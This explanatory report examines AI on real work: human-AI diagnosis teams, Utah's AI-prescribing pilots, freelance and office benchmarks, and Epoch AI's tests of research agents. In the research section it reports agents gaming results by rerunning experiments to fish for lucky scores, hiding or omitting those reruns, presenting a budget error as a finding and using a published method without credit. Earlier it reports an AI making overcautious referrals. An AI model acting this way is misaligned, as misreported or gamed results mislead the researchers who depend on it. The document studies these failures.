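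AI agents found the review's papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. The review includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the systems it covers are probably well behind those on sale in late 2026. It also mixes gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, which an employer might value very differently.

Some individual results are more favourable to people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2024 study of professional work in which people and AI together assessed published medical evidence with 89 to 96 per cent accuracy, better than either alone.

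The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed medical professionals with AI systems were more accurate than professionals or AI systems alone. Adding an AI to a group of people helped, and so did adding a person to a group of AIs. The researchers attribute this to people and AI making systematically different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

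Pooling opinions in this way is very different from giving one doctor the last word. Suppose two AI systems each read X-rays correctly 80 per cent of the time, the doctor from the earlier example is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are all unrelated. A majority vote would be right 83 per cent of the time:

0.8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.832

The doctor who lowered the AI's score by 5 points when she decided alone adds 3 points when she has one of three votes. But if the two AIs always made the same mistakes, her vote would never change the result. The gain from adding a person therefore depends on how much her mistakes differ from the AIs' mistakes, and it could shrink if AI systems stop making the mistakes that people catch. Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask a patient and noticing what the patient hasn't mentioned.

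### Utah lets an AI prescribe acne treatments

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can start adults on acne treatment without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review).

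The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out somewhat different terms. Two physicians must independently approve every prescription at first. Physicians begin reviewing prescriptions after the event only once they and the AI have agreed in at least 95 per cent of hundreds of cases, and the AI has never missed a rule that should have stopped it. Later, the physicians check at least a tenth of prescriptions each month.

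ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the pilot's AI can only select from approved treatments, using photographs of the face and structured clinical information, and cannot prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. People did the directional work in advance by choosing the condition, the permitted drugs, the patients to exclude and the level of agreement that would be good enough. The pilot tests whether AI can make the routine decision that remains. The change from approving every prescription to checking a sample is a change from collaboration to automation, although every prescription still goes out under a physician's licence.

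The obvious measure to watch is the overrule rate, the share of the AI's decisions that physicians reject. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in real cases, which means an overrule rate below 4 per cent. The rate would show roughly how much would change if the reviews stopped. A sudden rise could be a sign that the AI had begun to fail, and physicians' reasons for each rejection could help the company fix it.

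The overrule rate would not show who was right. In the X-ray example, the doctor overrules the AI on 15 images and is right on only five of them. A hospital that saw only the 15 might think it badly needed her. It could also wrongly conclude that it didn't need a physician if a tired one approved everything, because the overrule rate would fall to zero while the errors continued. Physicians who see the AI's recommendation first may also agree with it more readily than if they had examined the patient themselves. A hospital could check for this by having some physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

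Physicians also disagree with each other, so they could still regularly overrule an AI that matched a good physician. In an older Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* report that clinicians agreed with that AI as often as they agreed with each other. If this holds up, most of the disagreement between clinicians and the AI may be ordinary variation in medical opinion.

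The Doctronic results show how much an agreement rate can leave out. The company said before the pilot that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2 per cent of the time, according to Fortune (2026). In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals it recommended, as reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9 per cent they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, which need not mean that the renewal was wrong. The AI had also passed 28 per cent of all requests to a physician without recommending a renewal, and physicians thought 31 per cent of those referrals overcautious. For every 100 requests, that works out at:

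| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and the physician wanted more information | 6 |
| AI referred the case and the physician thought this appropriate | 19 |
| AI referred the case and the physician thought this overcautious | 9 |

So the AI reached a decision that physicians agreed with in about two-thirds of requests, not nine-tenths. It could raise its agreement rate by referring more of the difficult cases to physicians, but that would give them more work.

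The seriousness of the mistakes also matters. Choosing a slightly weaker cream is a minor error, but prescribing an unsuitable drug because a pregnancy was missed could do grave harm. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the company rated the disagreements in the Doctronic pilot on a published scale, and none in the early months was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Rare dangers are hard to find in a small pilot. If an AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 200, physicians who checked 100 patients would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing none. With 500 patients the chance falls to 8 per cent, but a small weekly sample would take a long time to reach that number.

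In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot, arguing that every renewal needs fresh clinical judgement because a patient may have developed side effects or may no longer need the drug. State officials refused in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This answers the worry about safety during the first phase, but not the board's argument about later phases. Whether that argument holds depends on whether physicians' reviews improve patients' health, which an agreement rate does not measure. A better test would assign patients at random to a physician, to the AI, or to the AI with a physician's review, and compare their skin and side effects after a few months.

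### Training people and dividing the work

People might contribute more if they learned when to trust AI. Training could teach the doctor where the AI tends to fail, or show her how often her own corrections are wrong. In the X-ray example, the joint score would rise from 75 to 92 if she kept all 12 answers that only she had right and otherwise followed the AI.

That room shrinks as the AI improves. If its accuracy rises from 80 to 95 per cent and hers stays at 60, she is right and the AI wrong on only 3 X-rays in 100, and the AI is right in 38 of their 41 disagreements. Even if she always knew when to overrule it, she would add only 3 percentage points, and wrongly overruling it three times would cancel that gain. Training people to check AI is therefore most useful while the AI still makes mistakes fairly often, or where a single missed error could do serious harm.

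Giving people more information about the AI's answer has had mixed results. In the 2024 review, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the 2026 review, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, but not necessarily over the AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues also cite experiments in which people did not perform best with the most accurate AI, because they found it harder to predict when it would be wrong.

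Dividing the work is the more promising approach. Suppose the AI can flag its 20 least certain readings out of 100 X-rays, and only 10 of those are right, compared with 70 of the other 80. If the doctor reads only the 20 uncertain X-rays, still at 60 per cent accuracy, she gets 12 right and the total rises from 80 to 82. She now improves the result, although she is no better at reading X-rays than before. She also reads a fifth as many, so the hospital may need fewer doctors unless it has many more X-rays to read.

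The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but too uncertain to show a real gain. In the larger 2026 review, some division of labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of people or AI did better alone. Other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

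In creative work, the order of the steps can matter as much as who does them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chen and Chan in which non-experts produced work closer to the experts' standard when AI commented on what they had written, while experts' work got worse when AI wrote the draft, because they stayed too close to it. An art director might therefore do better to sketch her own idea before asking an AI for ten more. But the study supports this only for the AI of its time, and a more capable system might produce a draft that she would be better off not changing.

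### Testing people and AI together

AI developers usually report how well a model performs by itself. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this steers research towards replacing people, because developers improve what they measure. They also want developers to test how well people work with each model, including whether it asks useful questions, expresses uncertainty and helps its user learn. Haupt and Brynjolfsson made a similar case in 2025 for what they called "centaur evaluations".

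Kulveit and his co-authors propose starting with real problems from open-source software. Participants would work in one of four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. Researchers would record how many problems each solved, how long it took and how good the code was. They would also record how often people overruled the AI and whether they were right to, which the Utah figures don't show. Participants would solve fresh problems without AI before and after the experiment, to show whether working with it had improved or eroded their skills.

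The main objection to tests with real participants is that recruiting programmers takes weeks, and their abilities vary so much that results are hard to reproduce. A developer can run an automatic test overnight. Kulveit and his co-authors would use automatic tests for early versions and save those with real participants for systems close to release. They suggest simulated people for the stages in between, but concede that these probably show too little of the bias and fatigue of real ones. Too little fatigue is a serious flaw in a test of whether a person will notice the AI's rare mistakes.

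A joint score could also mislead, because a model that did the whole task and left the person only to click "accept" might top a ranking of human-AI teams. The proposed experiment avoids this by including an AI-alone condition, which a public ranking would also need. Developers could then see whether a change to the model had made the person more useful or had only made the AI better. If the human contribution stayed at zero whatever developers tried, the benchmark would be measuring automation.

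## Freelance projects done from a client's brief

The Remote Labor Index measures only automation. An AI agent, which works through many steps with software tools and no person directing it, receives the kind of brief a client gives a freelancer. Human evaluators then compare its work with what a professional delivered for the same project. Much of the work is creative, such as animation, graphic design and music. In October 2025 the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3 per cent.

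### How the index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the index described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They advertised on the freelance platform Upwork for people willing to sell samples of past work, at an average of $41 a project. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had done an average of 89 jobs each, and collected 550 projects. After filtering these and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240. Each consists of a brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished version. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, computer-aided design, audio and architecture.

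The professionals reported that the average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60. A few large projects pull up both averages, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200. One project cost $22,500, nearly a sixth of the collection's total value. The averages imply pay of about $22 an hour, so the AI is competing with experienced freelancers, most of whom earn less than a typical American art director.

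The choice of projects lowers the score in some ways and raises it in others. Mazeika and colleagues left out most kinds of writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes the index harder than the freelance market as a whole. They also left out work that requires a team, conversation with the client or a long wait for results. The categories they dropped include brand strategy, project management and product management, in which a freelancer is especially likely to help decide what the client should do.

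Three trained evaluators assess each piece of AI work, and the majority decides. They read the brief, study the professional's version and ask whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The AI's version must also satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's. If the professional made small mistakes, the evaluators forgive similar ones by the AI. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

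The evaluators know which version is the AI's, which could bias them against it. At launch, they also spent an average of only 11 minutes on each assessment, although they could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost all the work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 3 per cent of projects at random would also agree 94 per cent of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). More reassuringly, the researchers re-examined every success and found no wrongly rejected work in a random sample of 50 projects. But evaluators now face many more close decisions, and the researchers expected agreement to fall as AI work improved.

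### An engagement ring with a new stone

One client wanted a design for an existing engagement ring with a different centre stone. The original stone had an emerald cut, which is rectangular with trimmed corners. The new one would have a marquise cut, an oval with a point at each end. The client supplied a photograph and a table of specifications, and asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

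The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows three AI models' attempts at a marquise ring beside the professional's. Claude Fable 5, made by Anthropic, produced a much better ring than earlier AI systems had, but closer inspection showed that its prongs, the metal claws that hold the stone in place, were simple and rounded. The Center calls them low-effort and unprofessional, and concludes that the work would not be accepted. Prongs on a marquise ring also have to protect the stone's two fragile points.

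The brief, as the Center summarises it, specifies the stone and the metals but doesn't mention prongs. The AI therefore seems to have followed its instructions and failed on a small design decision that a good jeweller would make without being told. Much of a professional's judgement consists of decisions like this, which nobody writes down because they are too minor or too obvious to the expert.

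A jeweller might have needed only a few minutes to tell the AI what was wrong with the prongs. If the AI had then fixed them, the two would have produced an acceptable ring with far less human work. But on the index, the ring counts as a failure, the same as an empty file. The automation rate can therefore be low even when AI is already very useful to professionals.

Failures at launch were often much cruder. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 46 per cent of the AI work, missing parts in 36 per cent and corrupted files in 18 per cent. Agents sent back eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones, and views of a house whose appearance changed from one picture to the next. Their few successes were mostly creative projects, such as logos, advertisements and sound effects for a retro video game, partly because creative projects make up most of the index. Even so, these successes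 are evidence against the idea that AI will master all routine work before it can do anything creative.

### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

The latest score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The table shows how the record has risen, with each percentage converted into a number of projects.

| Date | Best agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 per cent | 6 |
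| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 per cent | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 per cent | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 per cent | 99 |

Early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1 per cent, but US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The correction is small compared with the rise in scores. The newest score, based on 240 projects, has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, so luck in the selection of projects cannot explain the rise.

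Better models explain only part of it, because the testers also gave the AI much more to work with.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each project | Usually 1 hour | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending limit | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Little of it installed in advance | More than 30 professional applications |
| Checking | By the agent itself, if at all | By a separate critic agent |

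The critic agent opens the finished files, compares them with the brief and sends them back for changes until it approves them or the money runs out. The Center added it because agents tend to overrate their own work. Reviewing staff's work is one of an art director's main tasks, so with the critic, the system automates part of the directing as well as the drawing. The Center says the critic improves results but doesn't give a figure.

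To separate the model's effect from that of the tools, researchers would need to test an old model with the new tools and a new model with the old ones. The Center has published no such comparison, but some of its results narrow the possible explanations. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the testers had already extended the time limit and installed more software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5. The model scored only 3.75 per cent, according to the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. More time and software evidently did little for the models of that period.

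The record then nearly doubled, from 4.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was a better model and also had the critic, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent, and most of its gain over Opus 4.8 probably came from the model, because it was tested in the same round with the same software and a critic of its own. Its spending limit was three times as high, but mainly because it cost more for the same amount of text, and the Center chose both limits so that few projects would reach them.

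The most recent increase was the largest, with Anthropic reporting scores of 17.9 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. It reports about 21 per cent for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its own Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 was not using its highest effort setting. Anthropic's table doesn't list budgets or tools, but if they were similar for all four models, the improvement between the two Fable versions must come almost entirely from the model.

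The distinction matters for forecasts because testers can add a critic only once. If the recent gains had come mainly from such additions, progress might soon stop. The distinction matters less to a client, who can buy the model and the critic together.

A client would care more about the cost of failed attempts. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, the median price on the index, and the client tries an AI first and hires the freelancer only if it fails. With a 41.3 per cent chance of success, the attempt saves money on average only if it costs less than $83, including the client's time to check the work:

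0.413 × $200 ≈ $83

An attempt that used all of Fable 5's $150 budget would cost too much. For a project at the average price of $632.60, the limit on the cost of an attempt rises to $261. The index's own measure of savings includes only the cost of successful attempts, as if the client knew in advance which projects the AI would get right.

### Why the AI judge was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge. It compares the AI's work with the professional's and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it accepted about 3 per cent of the work of four older models, close to the 3.3 per cent that human evaluators had accepted. They then tried it on two newer models.

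| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge | Minimum number wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 (6.3 per cent) | 43 (17.9 per cent) | 28 |
| Opus 4.8 | 20 (8.3 per cent) | 45 (18.8 per cent) | 25 |

The AI judge overstated the results by a factor of two to three. Human evaluators would have rejected more than half of the work it accepted.

For example, one brief asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom and the 3D model behind them. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't come from the model. To detect this, a judge has to open the model in design software and look at the room from several angles. The Center says that agents are still weakest at this kind of computer use, so the AI judge had the same limitations as the AI it was judging.

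This also suggests why the adjustment on older models didn't carry over. When bad work looks bad, a judge can reach roughly the right pass rate from appearances alone. With newer models, the work's appearance has improved faster than its quality, so the judge passes more bad work. The critic agent may add to the problem because it makes the worker fix every fault it notices, and an AI judge is likely to miss the faults that remain too.

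The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so developers could use it to check whether a new version has improved. But its pass rates were too high, implying in mid-2026 that AI could do nearly a fifth of the projects when it could do less than a tenth.

Human judgement probably won't keep this advantage in its current form. The AI judge had to predict what a reasonable client would accept, and it seems to have failed mainly because it didn't inspect the work properly, rather than because it had poor taste. Agents are getting better at using computers, and a judge built on a newer model might have opened the bathroom file and found the fake. For now, human evaluators catch work that an AI would have sent to the client.

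### Longer projects were no harder

In programming, AI tends to do worse on tasks that take people longer, so researchers often describe a model by its time horizon, the length of human task that it can reliably complete. The Center for AI Safety tried this with the Remote Labor Index, but it didn't work because success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took professionals longer.

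Many of these projects take a long time because of fiddly manual work. Brand and Burnham describe three of the public examples. A set of short product animations for a pair of earbuds took 60 hours, an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments took 30, and pictures of a redesigned flat took 22. A person who draws or models every detail needs days, but an AI can generate some kinds of artwork in minutes. But the Center found that AI models still couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game by playing it, both of which a skilled person can do quite quickly.

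There may also be a modest relationship that the data don't show. The professionals reported their own hours, sometimes long after the work, and errors in those reports would make any real pattern look weaker. GPT-5.5 also passed only 15 projects, so dividing them by length leaves just a handful in each group.

Still, freelancers can't assume that big projects are safe. A 60-hour animation may be easier for AI than a two-hour job that depends on listening closely or reacting in real time. A project's price is a poor guide too, because freelancers charge more for work that takes them longer.

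### Office work and messy files

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers a much wider range of occupations. It includes 44 in which people do much of their work on a computer, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and either pick the better one or call it a tie.

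Mazeika and colleagues wrote in 2025 that GDPval's first results showed AI close to human parity on such tasks. Brand and Burnham report that in February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 per cent of its GDPval comparisons and tied 14 per cent, for a total of 74 per cent. They also describe APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor that tests work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

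| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Origin | Mostly real freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts |
| Usual result | Video, images, 3D models, audio | Documents and spreadsheets | Written answers |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Who judges | People | People | AI, with a list of facts to check |
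| Best score, February 2026 | 4 per cent | 74 per cent | 30 per cent |

Most of the gap between 4 and 74 per cent remains when the same model is tested on both benchmarks. GPT-5.2 scored 71 per cent on GDPval at a high effort setting and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index at a medium one. Language models learn mostly from text, and they were far better at writing a report than at making an animation in which every frame matches. The scores also mean slightly different things. An expert might prefer the AI's report to a colleague's even though both need corrections before they can be sent out, so a 74 per cent win-or-tie rate doesn't mean that AI could take over 74 per cent of the tasks.

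Some GDPval tasks have also become easier with time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5 per cent are set at a time that has now passed, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, so an AI with web access can look up what happened.

APEX-Agents is closer to ordinary office work in that the AI has to find what it needs in a file system full of duplicates, half-finished documents and other clients' papers. But APEX-Agents revised its tasks to make them harder for AI, so a score of 30 per cent may understate how well the same model would do on everyday work. Its AI judge has a simpler task than the one that failed on the freelance projects, because it only checks whether an answer contains particular facts.

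### What the client has already decided

One project that Manus completed successfully in 2025 called for two fun Halloween advertisements for Facebook. The client's brief supplied photographs of dishes, the slogan "Spooktacular Sale", a 20 per cent discount and a coupon code. Manus had to come up with the visual idea and carry it out, which is creative work. But someone had already decided to hold a sale and chosen the discount, the platform and the wording.

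Some briefs leave more decisions to the designer. The brief for the flat redesign requires three versions of the bathroom and six furniture layouts, and the designer must choose one layout for the detailed plans. To do this well, an AI must judge its own ideas, but it doesn't have to ask whether the owner needs a new bathroom or would be happier spending the money on something else.

A freelancer could at least raise the question, but the agents in the original tests were instructed not to ask any questions. The researchers also made sure that every brief was complete, and went back to the freelancers when something was missing. Some of the details may have emerged only after the freelancer and the client had discussed the job or looked at a draft. If so, the AI received those details without having to work them out with the client.

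This is close to Brand and Burnham's main criticism of all three benchmarks. The AI gets one set of instructions and submits one set of results, whereas people at work go back and forth to find out what is wanted. They also have to consider their company's policies and strategy, which these tasks leave out. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would show that AI is an excellent assistant for separate tasks, not a replacement for whole jobs. People would spend less time making things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Tests on less tidy work partly support this view. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

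The lack of conversation could also make AI look worse than it is. Clients often ask freelancers for changes, and an AI told "the prongs look cheap" might produce an acceptable ring on the second attempt. So a test with real clients might give a higher score and also show how much the clients had to contribute.

A perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would therefore show that AI can do a wide range of commissioned work and make many of the creative choices within it. The same model might be very good at telling a client that the sale is a mistake, but the index doesn't test for that.

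The trend is still worth taking seriously. A self-contained brief is unrealistic for most office jobs, but Brand and Burnham accept that it is more realistic for freelance work. For many freelancers the project is the whole job, so if a client can get it done without them, it does little to help them that the client still chose the aim.

The best score has also risen quickly, doubling roughly every three months according to the industry analyst Hinchcliffe in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Hinchcliffe warns that the current best, 41.3 per cent, is not the share of jobs that will disappear. One more doubling would bring the score to 83 per cent, and a second would take it past 100, so the pace must slow eventually. But even with much slower progress, AI would soon do most of these projects as well as the professionals did.

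Mazeika and colleagues expect that an AI able to do all current remote work, without being trained specifically for the test, could probably also do new kinds of work as they appeared. If they are right, freelancers who lose animation work can't count on moving to a newer kind of production work that AI hasn't learned.

Freelancers might do better to help clients decide what they need. When a restaurant's bookings fall, someone has to work out whether it needs a discount, better photographs or a different menu before the owner can write a brief for two Halloween advertisements. The Remote Labor Index covers only the work that comes after the brief.

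## Planning research and choosing what to try

Researchers often choose their own questions, decide what evidence would answer them, judge what the results mean and work out when to give up on an approach. Much of this is directional work. In 2026, several groups tested how well AI does it by giving agents real research projects. The agents did most of the engineering and had reasonable ideas, but they were much worse at noticing that an experiment had gone wrong or that an idea deserved a better test.

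### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

In February, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand his job over to AI. The AI failed every task, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the larger test that followed, the Epoch Automation Reports. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), each model received about as much background as a new employee, plus a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

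Epoch set the tasks and judged the results against a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Six models fell short when Hong tested them in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

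A score of 65 per cent is a fail because Epoch can't use two-thirds of a research report. Hong and colleagues write that if an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for changes. The score also doesn't mean that AI did 65 per cent of the work, since the requirements it met may have been the easier ones. In research design, for instance, models suggested promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

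Even a much higher score could leave most of the work unusable, because errors add up across requirements, as they do across a chain of automated tasks. An AI that meets each of 20 independent requirements 95 per cent of the time will meet them all only 36 per cent of the time. Raising 95 to 99 per cent would raise 36 to 82 per cent. Scores could therefore improve for a long time before Epoch can hand over many tasks to AI, and then it might hand over several at once.

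Until then, employees may still save time by correcting the AI's drafts, provided that they can find the mistakes. In a pilot experiment (a small trial before a full study) on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that would have been easy to miss. It set too low a token budget, the limit on how much text a model can produce, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

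Suppose, using invented figures, that a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly when it has room to finish. If the limit stops 22 per cent of its runs at random, its score falls to 62 per cent (0.78 × 0.8). In practice the limit would mostly stop the longest runs, which tend to be on the hardest questions, so the model's accuracy would seem to collapse on difficult problems, an interesting but false finding. A careful researcher would have looked at the blank answers, raised the limit and run the experiment again.

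GPT-6 Astra made an error of judgement. An employee who read only its write-up might have planned the full study around a finding that didn't exist. To catch the error, she would have had to look at the individual runs, which would have used up some of the time the AI had saved her.

Fable 5.1 had trouble with a different kind of judgement, knowing what to leave out. This is a bit like knowing how to shape the prongs on the engagement ring. The model was given many examples of Epoch's charts and asked for a new graphic, but it included so much information that the result was hard to read. Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple chart.

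Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. If the 11 remaining tasks average 65 per cent and the charting task would have scored 100, including it would raise the average to 68. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do well, the average could stay at 65 per cent for years while staff hand over more of their work. The number of tasks removed may therefore be more informative than the score.

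### Inventing a training method

Epoch also tested whether AI could discover something new about AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch chose the problem and the measure of success, and the agents had to come up with an idea, program it, analyse the results and decide whether to keep going.

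Owen and Bye compared the results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique that human researchers had published but that neither model had seen. A model trained with it learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of that technique's improvement, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and leaving out gains that Sol hadn't achieved legitimately, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

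The unearned gains came from luck. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. If a method is useless and the scores of individual runs vary around the old average with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically still beat that average by about 1.5 points. The models' reasoning shows they understood this. Fable 5 called its reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own.

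Owen and Bye therefore had to check everything the models submitted, which they say undercuts the value of using AI for research. A computer could calculate the score used to measure success, but a person still had to check whether the score meant what it appeared to.

The test did set a high bar. Owen and Bye compared the AI with a method that had already succeeded, and most researchers who spent 3,000 hours of computing on the same problem would probably not have found anything as good. The models fell well short of a successful paper, but the result doesn't show that they did worse than a typical researcher would have.

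Newer models had probably been trained on the paper, so Epoch could no longer test whether they would have had the idea. They still didn't match the original result, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra came closest, using a partial version of the published technique without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the technique but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments, without identifying its own attempts as the problem.

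### Six days on an open question

Owen and Bye gave the agents a number to improve, but many research questions don't come with one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Researchers who wrote those papers set out the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' answers as if reviewing for a major conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector that would warn users when the data going into a certain kind of model no longer resembled the data it was suited to.

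Kirgis and colleagues could instead have submitted the agents' papers to a conference anonymously, as other developers have done. One AI-generated paper passed review for a workshop and another for the main programme of a large conference. But conference reviewing is inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the ones that are accepted.

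The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did better than expected at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most of the technical problems that came up. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches.

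The agents ran into trouble when they tested those ideas. On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the detector question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt will fail.

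The tests were also too small to justify dropping the ideas that failed them. If a small experiment has a one-in-five chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops every idea after one failed experiment will discard four out of five good ideas. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas first, so they dropped those first. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as it discarded them.

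A separate AI also reviewed the agents' drafts in fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, such as the agent's hand-picking of character traits in the persona study. But it listed the serious faults alongside many small ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They also put too much weight on praise from one outside AI reviewer that was more lenient than the others. In the freelance projects, a critic helped the AI improve its work by pointing to specific faults, such as a missing file or an ugly prong. In the research, the right response to criticism was often to start again.

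Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, so more money might not have helped. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected it again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for the paper. It found more realistic data but otherwise failed in much the same way.

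Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders had also spent months on their own approaches, which they might prefer. Kirgis and colleagues point out that several members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they published the reviews and many of the records so that others could check their interpretation. They disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or just got stuck on their early conclusions. If the agents got stuck, a better set-up might solve the problem, for example by handing the question to a fresh agent every day. The agents could already have started fresh helpers for this purpose, but they rarely did.

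The agents reported their results more honestly than the ones in Epoch's test. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or distorted results to make their papers look stronger, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The difference may be due to the models, or to Epoch having asked for a higher score. Kirgis and colleagues say they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also have held Fable 5 back in Epoch's test.

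### What happens to AI's ideas when people try them

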